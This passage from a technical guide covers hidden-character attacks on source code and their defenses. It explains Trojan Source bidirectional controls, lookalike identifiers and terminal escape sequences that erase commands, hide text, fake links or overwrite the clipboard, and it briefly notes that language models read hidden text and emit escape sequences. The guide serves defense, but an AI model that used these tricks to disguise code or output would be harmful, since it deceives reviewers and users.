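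| Character | Prototype in the confusables data | NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic а | Latin a | Unchanged |
| Digit 1 | Lowercase l | Unchanged |
| œ | o, then e | Unchanged |
| Long s, ſ | f | s |

A program that used skeletons as names would treat `item1` and `iteml` as the same variable. NFKC keeps them distinct, so it can't be used to detect that a reader might confuse them.

The long s shows why a tool may need both the skeleton and the NFKC form of a name. In Python, a variable written `ſile` looks much like `file` but refers to the variable `sile`. A tool that applied NFKC before computing the skeleton would get "sile" and miss the resemblance to `file`. It has to compute the skeleton from the original spelling to find out what a reader might see, and apply NFKC separately to find out which variable Python will use.

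## Warnings and errors in compilers, code hosts and scanners

The checks that most programmers encounter search for particular characters, mainly the nine bidirectional controls in Boucher and Anderson's attack. This is simpler than comparing skeletons or normalized names. Code hosts, compilers and separate scanning tools have added such checks since 2021, but their rules differ, and some only warn where others stop with an error.

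Suppose someone proposes a harmful change to an open-source C project. The change contains the line described earlier, in which a check of `isAdmin` looks like code but is part of a comment. A reviewer reads the change on a code host, an automated system may test it, and a compiler then builds it, often for someone who has never looked at the source.

### On the code host

GitHub started warning about bidirectional text on October 31, 2021, the day before Boucher and Anderson published their work. According to GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021), users can ignore the warning if they meant to use the characters and the text is not malformed. Otherwise, GitHub advises them to open the file in an editor that shows the characters and check that each one is necessary. Boucher and Anderson report that the site also displays the characters' code points. The reviewer of the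 `isAdmin` change would therefore have a good chance of spotting the trick, but could still accept the change.

On May 1, 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a warning for hidden Unicode text in general. It cited AI in particular, because a language model may read text that a person cannot see. The announcement does not list the characters that trigger the warning. Ten months later, GlassWorm's operators altered at least 151 repositories on the site. The warning appears on a file's page, so it helps only if someone opens that page.

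The 2025 warning also does not cover lookalike letters, which are visible. daniel.haxx.se's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), a post by the lead developer of the download tool curl, criticized the warning two weeks later for not flagging a lookalike in a proposed change. Gitea, another code host, did highlight a similar substitution. GitHub replied the same day that it was treating the matter as a security issue and working on a fix.

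GitLab had gone further in 2021, when a security release on October 28 began marking both bidirectional controls and possible lookalikes, according to Boucher and Anderson. Atlassian's Bitbucket highlights bidirectional characters and, when the reader points at one, shows a warning that it could hide malicious code. In an undated test, Müller, who writes for the maker of a code comparison tool, found that none of the code hosts tested warned about invisible characters in variable names. The test may well predate GitHub's 2025 warning.

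### In continuous integration

Many projects use continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. A scan during this process can block a change that a reviewer has missed. Boucher and Anderson recommended such a scan as an immediate defense for projects whose compilers had no check, and suggested stopping the build if it finds a bidirectional control.

curl's developers did not wait for GitHub's fix. They added a job that scans every file in the repository and, as daniel.haxx.se describes it, validates every UTF-8 sequence. Such a scan can be much broader than a search for nine controls, particularly in a project that uses little besides ASCII. When a GCC developer at Red Hat searched the compiler's own source for non-ASCII characters, they turned up only in comments, mostly in contributors' names.

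A ban on non-ASCII characters outside an approved list would catch reordering controls, Cyrillic lookalikes and hidden variation selectors. It would miss tricks that need only ASCII, such as a capital I in place of a lowercase l, a stray carriage return, or an escape sequence. A project with Russian comments and Arabic messages could not use such a ban.

A project can also use the compiler as its scanner. In November 2024, maflcko proposed in *build* that Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, turn on GCC's strictest setting for bidirectional controls, since the code didn't need them. GCC only checks the files it compiles, but a repository usually contains scripts and configuration files too. For this reason, the Rust Security Response WG advised projects with files in other languages to search the whole repository and its dependencies for the nine code points, in *Security advisory for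 rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021).

### GCC's warning

If the `isAdmin` change gets as far as GCC, version 12 or later warns about it without being asked. The option is called `-Wbidi-chars`, and GCC's *Options to Request or Suppress Warnings* lists these settings:

| Setting | What GCC reports |
|---|---|
| `none` | Nothing |
| `unpaired` (the default) | Controls still open at the end of a comment, string or similar unit |
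| `any` | Any use of a bidirectional control |
| `ucn`, combined with `unpaired` or `any` | Also controls written as escapes, such as `\u202E` |

The warning applies to comments, strings, character constants and identifiers. Red Hat's *prevent trojan source attacks gcc 12* (2022), an account by one of its developers, explains that the first version was hard to understand. GCC quoted the suspicious line, and the line was as misleading in the warning as it had been in the file. GCC now replaces every non-ASCII character in such a quotation with a visible escape, which also puts the text back in its stored order. The quotation for the `isAdmin` line begins:

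```
/*<U+202E> } <U+2066>if (isAdmin)<U+2069> ...
```

The check now visibly comes after the `/*` that opens the comment. Beneath the line, GCC labels the unclosed controls and marks where the comment ends. Another option prints the bytes instead, so U+202E appears as `<e2><80><ae>`.

GCC 12 detected C versions of all three of Boucher and Anderson's techniques in Red Hat's tests. But it only issues a warning and still builds the program unless the project is configured to treat warnings as errors. Someone installing a package from source may overlook the warning among hundreds of other messages.

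GCC added the `ucn` setting because of a false alarm. At first the warning also covered control characters written as escapes, and Polacek (2022), in *preprocessor*, changed this after the warning broke the build of LibreOffice, an office suite. LibreOffice puts an escaped left-to-right override before an existing piece of text, so the string containing the override lacks the character that ends it. GCC's *Bug 104030* calls a warning about this "overzealous" because no editor known to the developers turns such an escape into a working control. The developers kept the check as an option because escapes in identifiers, or in programs that write other programs, could still cause confusion.

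### Rust's errors and LLVM's separate tool

Rust refuses to compile a file like this. Version 1.56.1, released on November 1, 2021, added one lint for string literals and another for comments. Both reject any of the nine controls, even in a properly closed pair. Debian's copy of *unicode-control-codepoints.stderr*, the expected output of a Rust compiler test, labels each control with its escape and includes advice to delete the characters if nobody meant to include them. Programmers who need them in a string can use the suggested escapes instead. A project can also switch the lints off.

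The lints leave out the three marks among Unicode's 12 bidirectional controls. On the day of the release, Wilk (2021) asked in *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, whether the omission was deliberate. The Rust code for the literal lint still listed only nine controls in December 2025. Adding the marks would not be enough to catch the earlier example of the disguised left shift, because neither lint checks code outside strings and comments.

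Rust's developers have since extended the same rule to Cargo, the tool that builds Rust packages. A package's manifest contains its name, description and dependencies, and a text-direction control in the description could mislead someone choosing a package. In May 2026, *feat(lints): Add deny-by-default text_direction_codepoint lints* (Lo, 2026) added one lint for comments in the manifest and another for strings. The lints are separate because some packages may have good reasons to use the raw characters in a string, and because Cargo removes comments on publication but leaves strings unescaped. In June 2026 the Rust tests for these lints still needed a flag for experimental features.

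LLVM's check for C and C++ is in clang-tidy, the separate tool that also looks for lookalike names. The check, *misc-misleading-bidirectional*, warns about unterminated bidirectional controls in comments and string literals, and its documentation uses the `isAdmin` program as an example. A project that runs clang-tidy in continuous integration would find the harmful change, but building the program with LLVM's compiler, clang, does not run this check.

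### One string under two rules

These tools follow two rules. Rust's lints and GCC's `any` setting object to every control on their lists, while clang-tidy and GCC's default object only to controls that nobody has closed. Dart's *text_direction_code_point_in_literal*, from the documentation of Google's Dart language, has a harmless string on which they disagree. With escapes in place of the hidden characters, it is:

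```
var label = '\u202AInteractive text\u202C';
```

The English words already run from left to right, so the left-to-right embedding and its closing control change nothing on screen. Dart's analyzer follows the strict rule and reports the raw string twice, once for each control. GCC's default setting would accept the same string in a C program. The table compares it with some variations:

| Text, on a left-to-right line | What appears | Ban all nine | Ban only unterminated |
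|---|---|---|---|
| Label with both raw controls | Normal text | Reported | Accepted |
| Label without the closing control | Normal text | Reported | Reported |
| Label with both controls as escapes | The escapes | Accepted | Accepted |
| The earlier C++ strings, each with a right-to-left mark | Misleading code | Accepted | Accepted |

The strict rule causes little trouble in strings, because a programmer can write the control as an escape and the running program produces the same text. In a comment, an escape is just more visible text, so someone who needs a control to keep mixed Hebrew and English readable has to do without it. Boucher and Anderson preferred the narrower rule for this reason.

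Their claim that closed controls cannot distort the code outside them is true of isolates but not of embeddings, as the earlier example of the Hebrew title and page count shows. The strict rule would catch a raw embedding like that one.

Neither rule catches the marks in the last row of the table. GCC's `any` setting should do better, because its documentation doesn't limit bidirectional controls to nine characters.

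### The scans of GitHub and crates.io

Boucher and Anderson looked for earlier attacks with a search pattern for unterminated controls in strings and comments, which also served as a test of the narrower rule. GitHub ran the pattern on all public commits (recorded sets of changes) from January to mid-October 2021 that contained source code, excluding markup languages. Of more than a billion commits, 7,444 matched, and these led to 2,096 different files still in public repositories in October.

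Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of the results to be false positives. Some were file paths that began with an unclosed left-to-right embedding. Others were malformed strings in right-to-left languages, or translated message templates that contained control characters. Boucher and Anderson suspect that most came from development tools that insert a control character to force a text direction without closing it.

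The other 1.2% used techniques similar to theirs, though none of the cases they describe is an attempt to sneak a change past a reviewer:

- Slither, a tool that checks programs for the Ethereum blockchain, searches for right-to-left overrides. Its example of the danger used one to swap two single-letter variables.
- Several JavaScript programs used bidirectional controls to make their code harder to read, which is not necessarily malicious.
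- Two recipients of the confidential reports had experimented with the technique in public before the agreed date.
- Several programs generated deceptive file names of the kind that criminals were emailing in 2011.

Although 98.8% of the scan's matches were false positives, Boucher and Anderson say this does not imply a high rate of false alarms in practice, and they expect the number to fall as developers fix the tools responsible. The scan's numbers support the first point, because how often programmers see a false alarm depends on how many ordinary commits match at all. If the percentage applies to commits, about 7,355 harmless ones matched, or roughly one in 136,000. At that rate, a project with 10,000 commits a year would get a false alarm about once every 14 years.

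But that is an average, and the harmless matches were probably not spread evenly. A team that writes in Arabic, or uses a tool that puts an unclosed control in every file path, could get an alarm every week. A compiler also checks the whole file at every build, so one old control can produce the same warning for years. The rule would rarely affect most English-language projects, and many of the projects it did affect would have a legitimate need for the characters.

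The scan also shows that most warnings, though rare, will have an innocent cause. A reviewer who has dismissed several may dismiss the next one too. An error that stops the build at least forces someone to deal with the character.

The scan measured only unterminated controls, so it gives no rate for the strict rule. It also did not cover private code or commits before 2021, and its pattern could not find right-to-left marks or lookalike letters.

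Better evidence on the strict rule comes from crates.io, Rust's package registry. On October 17, 2021, Rust's security team searched every version of every package on it for any of the nine controls, closed or not. Only five packages contained one, and none of the uses was malicious. Rust could therefore treat the characters as an error without breaking much existing code. The result may not hold for programming languages whose source code contains more right-to-left text.

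### Who should be responsible

The Java team left the problem to code editors and did not change the language. LLVM's developers agreed that a check was useful but kept it out of the compiler for performance reasons. Others who want to keep it out of compilers say that a compiler's job is to compile, and that such a check belongs in linters, which are tools that look for suspicious code.

Even the projects that added compiler checks to protect their users did not accept that their compilers were at fault. GCC's *Bug 103026* contains the statement "This is not a compiler bug", and the Rust team also denied that its compiler was flawed.

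Boucher and Anderson agree that this is technically a problem with the language, not the compiler. They still want every compiler that accepts Unicode to check by default, with a dedicated option to turn the check off. They cite `gets`, an unsafe C input function, as a precedent. Most C compilers warn about it, although a linter could do so instead. A default check reaches people who have never heard of the attack, including those who build other people's code and never see a code host's warning. LLVM's concern about speed is harder to assess without measurements, but GCC runs its check by default while reading source files, so its developers evidently found the effect on speed acceptable.

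The Unicode Consortium emphasizes display and diagnostics more than prohibitions in the language. It asks languages to allow some directional characters between tokens, where they can keep right-to-left names from disrupting the display of the surrounding code. Boucher and Anderson's simplest remedy, a ban on directional controls in languages and compilers, would conflict with that recommendation.

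The Consortium also recommends a tool that removes unnecessary directional characters from a source file and inserts the ones needed to display it correctly. A project could require every file to go through this tool, so that its code displays correctly even on a code host that orders text incorrectly. The tool must identify where each string, comment and name begins and ends, so each programming language needs its own version. A scanner that rejects all 12 bidirectional controls could also reject the characters the tool inserts.

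## Displaying suspicious characters without breaking multilingual text

Compilers and scanners decide whether code may contain a character. An editor or code review page also has to decide how to show it, and many characters that can disguise code are part of normal spelling in some language. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the Persian word for "update", romanized as *be-ruz*, which has a zero-width non-joiner between its two parts:

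| Stored code points | Word |
|---|---|
| U+0628 U+0647 U+200C U+0631 U+0648 U+0632 | be-ruz, "update" |
| U+0628 U+0647 U+0631 U+0648 U+0632 | the name Behrooz |

Without the non-joiner, the second letter joins the third, so the two words look different. The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs the zero-width joiner to combine two consonants in "Sri" into one written form.

### Five ways to treat a character

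| Treatment | What the reader learns | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Apply it normally | The word as written, but not that it contains a hidden character | Reviewers, who may miss a harmful one |
| Mark it and keep its effect | The word, and where the hidden character is | People who use the character often and see many marks |
| Replace it with a visible escape | The exact code point | Readers of the language, because the word or sentence no longer looks right |
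| Remove it | Nothing, and perhaps the wrong word | The writer, whose text changes, and any reviewer who trusts the display |
| Refuse the text | That it contains a forbidden character | The writer, who has to reword it or use an escape |

Removing invisible characters from the display can create the kind of problem it is meant to prevent. If a program had variables called be-ruz and Behrooz, an editor that dropped the non-joiner from its display would make the two names look identical.

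Escapes are precise, but they can be hard to read in right-to-left text. W3C's guide *Working with source code markup and code examples for RTL scripts* shows that `&#x200F;`, the HTML escape for a right-to-left mark, can appear as `;x200F#&` in a simple editor set to right-to-left. W3C prefers an editor that draws visible markers for the raw characters.

How much a ban on suspicious characters disrupts legitimate text depends on where it applies. In 2022, Davis and colleagues proposed that a basic linter could forbid bidirectional controls everywhere except in end-of-line comments, where no code follows that they could reorder. Under a complete ban, someone writing a comment in mixed Hebrew and English might have to reword or split it. Davis and colleagues also warned against applying such bans to plain text and Markdown files, which need the controls for ordinary writing.

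### Marking a character without canceling it

The Unicode Consortium recommends that editors offer an option to show all default-ignorable characters. It suggests a different marking for each kind:

| Character | Suggested marking |
|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | A vertical bar drawn over the text at that position |
| Zero-width joiner | The same bar with a small x on top |
| Variation selector | An outline around the character it belongs to |
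| Left-to-right mark | ↱ |
| Right-to-left mark, Arabic letter mark | ↰ |
| The nine other bidirectional controls | The abbreviation, such as RLE or PDF |

The markings for joiners and directional marks take up no space, because these characters are common and some occur inside words. If an editor inserted a symbol into a Persian word instead of drawing it over the word, the symbol would change how the letters join. The nine other controls are rarer and easier to misuse, so they get more prominent labels. The Consortium prefers abbreviations to code point numbers, which few people can read.

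Ideally, an editor would not mark a joiner or non-joiner that the text requires. The non-joiner in be-ruz needs no bar, but a joiner between the f and i of `finland` does not belong there and should get one. Readers should also be able to turn off some kinds of marking and keep others.

A marker must not cancel the character's effect. One of the Consortium's examples is an Arabic string that says YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. It begins with a right-to-left embedding and ends with the control that closes it. With capitals standing for Arabic letters, the two possible displays are:

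```
Effect kept:      Google FO YRAIDISBUS YouTube
Effect canceled:  YouTube FO YRAIDISBUS Google
```

An Arabic reader starts at the right, so the first line has the correct meaning, but the second means that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. An editor that canceled the embedding to label it would mislead the reader about a harmless string. Writing the controls as escapes causes the same problem in the source code, although the running program displays the sentence correctly.

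In 2022, Davis and colleagues had proposed the opposite. They suggested replacing each control with a small label, called a "chit", and ordering the text as if the label were a neutral character, so that the control would no longer reorder anything. This would expose a disguised line of code, much as GCC's quoted warnings do, but it would also reverse the meaning of the sentence about YouTube.

The later advice is safe only if an editor has another way to stop control characters from changing how code is displayed. If the editor labels the override in the `isAdmin` comment but otherwise displays the line as plain text, the check still appears to be outside the comment. The Consortium therefore also recommends that editors use the code's structure to order each line on screen, so that a control character affects only the comment or string that contains it.

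### Ordering a line by its structure

The Consortium's method, called basic ordering, has three steps:

1. Split the line into atoms, the pieces whose order matters to the programming language. Names, operators and runs of spaces are atoms. The text of a string or comment is a separate atom from the marks around it.
2. Place the atoms from left to right in their stored order.
3. Apply the Bidirectional Algorithm inside each atom, as if nothing else were on the line.

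Here is a line of Rust, adapted from one of the Consortium's C++ examples, with capitals standing for Hebrew letters:

```
Stored:          return "MEOW"; // PLACEHOLDER.
Plain text:      return "REDLOHECALP // ;"WOEM.
Basic ordering:  return "WOEM"; //.REDLOHECALP
```

As plain text, the line is almost unreadable. Everything between the first and last Hebrew letters is neutral, so the renderer reverses the whole stretch, and most of the comment ends up inside the quotation marks. Nobody has added a bidirectional control or tried to deceive anyone.

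The line has nine atoms:

| Atom | Text | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | return | return |
| 2 | a space | a space |
| 3 | " | " |
| 4 | MEOW | WOEM |
| 5 | " | " |
| 6 | ; | ; |
| 7 | a space | a space |
| 8 | // | // |
| 9 | a space, then PLACEHOLDER. | .REDLOHECALP, then a space |

The Hebrew word in atom 4 still runs from right to left, as it should, but it no longer moves the semicolon. A comment takes its direction from its first strong letter, so all of atom 9 runs from right to left and its period appears at the left, where a Hebrew sentence ends. The same method fixes the earlier comparison of x + TAV with 1, because the name, the equals signs and the number are separate atoms.

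Atoms should not be too small. If an editor ignored the Bidirectional Algorithm and placed every character from left to right, Hebrew and Arabic would run backward. In the Consortium's example, an Arabic string displayed this way looks like a badly drawn "welcome", but the program prints "forbidden father". Numbers are not split in the usual way. Even a hexadecimal number with separators, such as `0xDEAD'BEEF`, is a single atom that always runs from left to right.

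An editor may also let users display the atoms from right to left. The Consortium says the direction should depend on the user's choice and not on the file's contents, so that a contributor cannot change the layout by adding a Hebrew letter at the top.

A web page can produce basic ordering with ordinary HTML by putting each atom in its own element and setting that element's text direction. Pages with syntax highlighting probably have most of these elements already, so a code host would mainly need to add the direction.

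Coloring is not a substitute for correct ordering. Davis and colleagues give an Ada example in which hidden reordering swaps two strings:

```
Displayed:  7 * "0"&"1"
Stored:     7 * "1"&"0"
```

The multiplication repeats a string, so a reader expects 00000001, but the program produces 11111110. Both strings have the same color, and nothing looks wrong.

HTML and other markup need more than basic ordering. The W3C guide has a paragraph with an Arabic title attribute and Arabic content, which looks like this in simplified form:

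```
Stored:     <p title="ARABIC">ACTIVITY!</p>
Displayed:  <p title="YTIVITCA<"CIBARA!</p>
```

The title and the content have changed places, and the bracket between them points the wrong way. An editor can fix the tag by treating its parts as atoms, but the content should follow the direction the web page sets. For such cases, the Unicode Consortium has a second ordering method that keeps each piece of syntax together and stops it from breaking up the surrounding sentence. The method also covers search patterns and strings containing escapes, but it is harder to implement because the editor has to determine how the pieces nest.

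Neither method helps with two names that look alike, since each name is a single atom. That requires the skeleton comparison described earlier.

### Conversion to plain text

Programs often display source code without accounting for its structure, for example in e-mailed patches, version control diffs in a terminal, and lines quoted in compiler error messages. For these cases, the Consortium recommends the tool mentioned earlier, which corrects the directional characters in the file itself. The Consortium calls this method conversion to plain text. A converted line appears in the right order in any program that applies the ordinary Bidirectional Algorithm from left to right.

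For the Rust line above, the result is:

```
return "MEOW"<LRM>; //<FSI> PLACEHOLDER.
```

The string's text ends in a right-to-left letter, so the conversion needs a left-to-right mark before the next piece of code. It puts the mark just after the closing quotation mark, the first place where it won't change the string. The comment begins with a right-to-left letter, so the conversion also puts a first strong isolate before the comment's text. An end-of-line comment needs no closing character, because the isolate's effect stops at the end of the line.

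The conversion also undoes some of the earlier deceptions. It first removes any left-to-right and right-to-left marks already between tokens. In the Rust function with the disguised shift, it would delete the two right-to-left marks around the operator, which would then display correctly as `<<`. If a block comment contains an unclosed control, the conversion adds a character to close the control. If a string contains one, the conversion reports an error instead, because the added character would become part of the program's data.

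Sometimes the conversion adds a mark that the line doesn't need yet. Take this assignment, before and after an edit in a plain text editor:

```
Before the edit:          VAT := X;
After, without the mark:  1 =: VAT + X;
After, with the mark:     VAT := 1 + X;
```

The first version looks right without a mark after the name. But when a programmer changes X to 1 + X, the number moves to the left unless the mark is already there. The conversion is also idempotent, so a team can run it on every save without adding extra marks.

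Some lines can't be fixed this way. Davis and colleagues give an example that uses a C++ raw string, which ends only at a closing parenthesis followed by a quotation mark. Here A and B stand for Hebrew letters:

```
Displayed:  printf(R"((B)A"?password:")");
Stored:     printf(R"(A(B)"?password:")");
```

The displayed code seems to print one long string that contains the word "password". In the stored code, the string ends after B, and the program prints the contents of the variable `password`. A left-to-right mark placed to correct the display would become part of the string, so the Consortium suggests reporting an error instead of inserting the mark. An editor that uses basic ordering can correct the display without changing the file by showing the string's end as a separate atom.

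The conversion also requires a language that accepts marks between tokens, as Rust does. Ada 2012 allows any format character there.

No released formatter seems to implement the conversion. The best-documented attempt concerns rustfmt, Rust's standard formatter. Manishearth (2023), in *Implement the "conversion to plain text" algorithm from DUTS #55*, proposed adding it as an option, and two people working on rustfmt agreed. They had no library to reuse. Because rustfmt works from a syntax tree that omits spaces and comments, and doesn't track the new line breaks, one contributor planned to split the finished output into atoms again. Another wrote a trial version over a weekend but didn't connect it to the library that supplies each character's direction. In June 2025 Manishearth's request was still open and unassigned.

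The converted line above contains a raw first strong isolate in a comment, which Rust's lint for comments rejects by default, so running the conversion could stop a project's code from compiling. Manishearth pointed out this conflict and proposed changing the lint to follow the Consortium's guidance. In principle, the conversion also conflicts with GCC's default warning, because it deliberately leaves this control open.

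### Highlighting in Visual Studio Code

In late 2021, Visual Studio Code began showing directional control characters by default, according to its release notes, *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021). The example in the notes is a function call that transfers money and contains a right-to-left override.

The next release went much further. Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) describes default highlighting for uncommon invisible characters and for characters that resemble ASCII. In folders the user has not marked as trusted, the editor highlights every non-ASCII character. The notes recommend this mode for reviewing unfamiliar code, because the ordinary check is approximate and depends on the font and language settings. Highlighting is off by default in Markdown documents.

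People who write in non-Latin alphabets immediately noticed the editor flagging their ordinary text. In *vscode after update (November 2021 (version 1.63)) Unicode highlighting*, Sheibak asked how to stop it from flagging Persian words, after it warned that the letter ه could be confused with a Latin o. Scissors38th opened a project and found a box around almost every Greek character. One reply to Sheibak suggested adding letters to a list of allowed characters, but apparently they could only be added one at a time.

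These complaints illustrate the Unicode Consortium's objection to highlighting individual characters for looking like ASCII. It says this causes an "unacceptable" rate of false positives in non-Latin scripts, so people who use those scripts will turn the feature off. These users are also the most likely to leave a letter from the wrong keyboard in a name. The Consortium instead recommends comparing whole names and checking chunks of names for mixed scripts.

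Microsoft's developers kept the highlighting but added two settings to narrow it. Visual Studio Code's *January 2022 (version 1.64)* (2022) describes one that allows characters common in chosen languages, which by default include the languages of the editor and the operating system. At first, this setting supported only languages with a Visual Studio Code language pack. The other setting lets users exclude strings from highlighting.

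A month later, the editor began taking the surrounding word into account. According to Visual Studio Code's *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022), it no longer highlights a lookalike or invisible character in a word of non-ASCII characters if at least one character in the word can't be mistaken for an ASCII character. This resolves Sheibak's complaint for most Persian words. In be-ruz, for example, the first letter doesn't resemble any ASCII character, so the editor highlights neither the ه nor the non-joiner.

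The table applies this rule and the Unicode Consortium's checks to several examples, assuming a trusted folder and an English-language system:

| Text | Visual Studio Code's rule | Unicode's checks |
|---|---|---|
| be-ruz with its necessary non-joiner | Not highlighted | Accepted |
| be-ruz with a second, useless non-joiner | Not highlighted | Reported |
| оса, Russian for "wasp" | All three letters highlighted | Accepted, unless a lookalike name is also present |
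| HTTPЗапрос | The Cyrillic З, а, р, о and с highlighted | Accepted |
| HTTPОтвет with a Latin O by mistake | The correct Cyrillic е highlighted, but not the O | Reported |
| sayHello with a Cyrillic H | The H highlighted | Reported |

Someone whose keyboard has a key for the zero-width non-joiner may well type one by mistake in a name where it has no visible effect. The name looks the same but is now different, so the program may fail to compile for no visible reason. To catch the mistake, a tool has to know where a non-joiner can affect the letters around it. The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing both the joiner and the non-joiner in names, but only where they can affect the surrounding letters.

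In the last example, the false sayHello, the editor draws a box around the Cyrillic H without needing a second name for comparison. But the language setting weakens this protection for the people the Consortium is most concerned about. On a Russian-language system, the editor allows Cyrillic letters by default, so it would not box the H. A Russian programmer could review the code in an untrusted folder, but the editor would then highlight every Russian comment as well.

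The two changes address much of the complaint about false positives, but partly by giving up detection in multilingual code. For a project written entirely in English, the highlighting is still a useful check that takes little effort.

### From the working group to current tools

When Davis and colleagues proposed a working group in January 2022, they listed only a few tools that already dealt with these problems. One was Visual Studio, because it already placed tokens from left to right. This may be why the disguised programs looked garbled in its Windows version in the 2021 tests. Davis and colleagues concluded that compiler and editor developers could not be expected to find general Unicode advice and work out how it applied to code. They proposed writing guidance specifically for these developers, adding functions to Unicode's software library, and asking MITRE for more accurate wording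 in the vulnerability records.

According to Davis, the group's first results came in September 2022, when the Consortium added advice on source code to its rules for bidirectional text and for identifiers. The Consortium circulated a draft of the new standard for public review in 2023 and announced the finished version that September as Unicode Technical Standard #55 (UTS #55), *Unicode Source Code Handling*. The group then disbanded but kept a list of its members in case the Consortium needed them again.

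Version 2 of UTS #55, from January 2024, was still current in August 2026. *Unicode 18.0.0* lists five technical standards that the Unicode Consortium updates together with the main Unicode Standard because their data files cover the same characters, but UTS #55 is not one of them.

Support for the standard is uneven:

| Tool | What it does | Where it differs or falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio, and Visual Studio Code since version 1.66 | Basic ordering | Comments always run from left to right |
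| Windows Notepad | The suggested markings for joiners and directional marks | A plain text editor, so it has little use for atoms |
| WebStorm | Lets the user choose the direction of strings and tokens | By default, a string's direction depends on its opening text |
| CodeMirror, a component for web-based editors | Can keep pieces of syntax together | Requires an optional extension |
| Rust | Accepts directional marks between tokens | Treats only the line feed as a line ending |
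| rustfmt | No conversion to plain text as of June 2025 | – |

Visual Studio would put the period in the earlier example's Hebrew comment on the right, which is the wrong end of the sentence but does not affect the code. WebStorm's text direction setting, described in JetBrains' *Text direction* (2025), departs by default from the standard, which would give strings the same direction as the atoms unless the user chose otherwise. WebStorm's default probably suits someone who writes whole sentences in Arabic, though. CodeMirror's *Example* uses its extension to keep HTML tags readable inside right-to-left text.

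In August 2025, Xue tested five editors on one web page containing right-to-left text (*Testing source code containing RTL text*, 2025). WebStorm, Visual Studio Code and Sublime Text 4 displayed it correctly, while Zed and Phoenix Code did not. The two failures show that new editors do not automatically order such text correctly. Because the test used only one page, it does not establish that the other three editors follow the whole standard.

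An editor that handles code well may still mishandle text in its other panels. In June 2026, moeyd_alwazzan reported in *Arabic RTL chat text renders with broken BiDi layout on Windows* that Cursor, an AI coding tool built on Visual Studio Code, scrambled Arabic chat messages that contained English words. The reply on Cursor's forum called this a "known, long-standing issue" and pointed to workarounds that users had written.

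## Terminal escape sequences that overwrite or hide output

A terminal treats some characters as commands, which can erase or replace text already on the screen. Someone who inspects a script or log in a terminal may therefore see only part of it. An editor can instead mark a hidden character and still show the text around it.

### How a terminal processes text

Most terminals today are terminal emulators, programs that imitate older text terminals such as the VT100 from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The window is a grid of cells, and a cursor marks the cell where the next character will go. When a printable character arrives, the terminal puts it in that cell, replacing whatever was there, and moves the cursor one cell to the right. A control character makes the terminal carry out a function instead.

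Moy, Gildea and Dickey (2025), in *XTerm Control Sequences*, list the functions of xterm, a long-established terminal emulator. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Function | Stored as | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Carriage return | U+000D | Moves the cursor to the start of the row |
| Backspace | U+0008 | Moves the cursor one cell left without erasing anything |
| Line feed | U+000A | Moves the cursor down one row |
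| Control Sequence Introducer (CSI) | ESC [ | Starts a short command, such as one that moves the cursor, erases text or changes colors |
| Operating System Command (OSC) | ESC ] | Starts a command that contains text, such as a window title |

A CSI command ends with a letter that selects the function, and any numbers before the letter are its parameters. `ESC [ 2 K` erases the whole row, and `ESC [ A` moves the cursor up one row. An OSC command ends with a terminating character or sequence.

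CSI and OSC also have one-byte forms among the C1 controls, numbered 80 to 9F in hexadecimal. The byte 9B means the same as `ESC [`. This conflicts with UTF-8, which uses 9B as part of longer characters and stores U+009B itself as two bytes, C2 9B. According to Moy and colleagues, xterm does not act on C1 controls decoded from UTF-8. But in an audit of terminal emulators published on dgl.cx in 2023, David Leadbeater found that Kitty, WezTerm and terminals based on the VTE library accepted these controls by default.

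### A command that disappears

Suppose that a file called `colors.txt` contains two commands. The first line ends with a comment that holds two escape sequences, shown here with ESC written out:

```
echo red #<ESC>[2K<ESC>[A
echo blue
```

The program `cat` copies the file to the terminal unchanged. If the `cat` command itself is on row 1, the cells of row 2 change like this:

| Terminal receives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Cursor afterward |
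|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `echo red #` | e | c | h | o | | r | e | d | | # | Row 2, column 11 |
| `ESC [ 2 K` | | | | | | | | | | | Row 2, column 11 |
| `ESC [ A` | | | | | | | | | | | Row 1, column 11 |
| Line feed | | | | | | | | | | | Row 2, column 1 |
| `echo blue` | e | c | h | o | | b | l | u | e | | Row 2, column 10 |

The line feed returns the cursor to column 1 because Unix systems normally add a carriage return to it. Without the `ESC [ A`, the second command would appear on row 3, and the blank row above it might look suspicious.

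The screen shows only `echo blue`. Scrolling back does not recover the erased text, because the terminal no longer stores it. A shell that runs the file reads both lines, ignores the comment, and prints "red" and then "blue".

Two shorter versions do not need ESC at all. Here `<CR>` is a carriage return, `<BS>` a backspace and `<SP>` a space:

```
echo red #<CR>echo blue<SP>
echo red #<BS><BS><BS><BS><BS>blue<SP>
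```

Both commands display as `echo blue`, with the final space covering the `#`. In the second, five backspaces move the cursor from column 11 to the r of "red". Running either one in a shell prints only "red", because everything after the `#` is a comment. A shell, unlike Python, does not treat a lone carriage return as the end of a line. Leadbeater uses a similar backspace example to show that plain ASCII text can be deceptive even on a terminal with no escape sequences.

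### Concealed text, links, titles and the clipboard

A file can also hide text without erasing it. The sequence `ESC [ 8 m` makes the text that follows invisible on terminals that support it. Setting the text and background to the same color has much the same effect on most other terminals.

The OSC 8 escape sequence creates a link whose label can differ from its target, as on a web page. A link that reads `docs.example.com` can open a page on `example.org`. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, a December 2024 post about escape sequences in language model output, tested such links in two terminals. Apple's Terminal did not make them clickable. Visual Studio Code's terminal did, but it asked the user to confirm before opening the address.

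Another OSC command sets the window title. If the command is left unterminated, the terminal may treat the text that follows as part of the title and not print it. Leadbeater showed that a visitor could use this to hide entries in the log of Python's simple web server, which printed each requested address to the terminal without escaping control characters.

The OSC 52 escape sequence lets a program access the clipboard. Few terminals let a program read the clipboard, but several let it write, so displaying a file that contains the sequence can replace whatever the user last copied. Embrace The Red found that most of the terminals it tested removed a final newline from the new clipboard text, but some did not. A newline can make a shell run a pasted command immediately, unless the shell and terminal use bracketed paste, which marks pasted text so that the shell waits for Enter.

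### From title reports to typed commands

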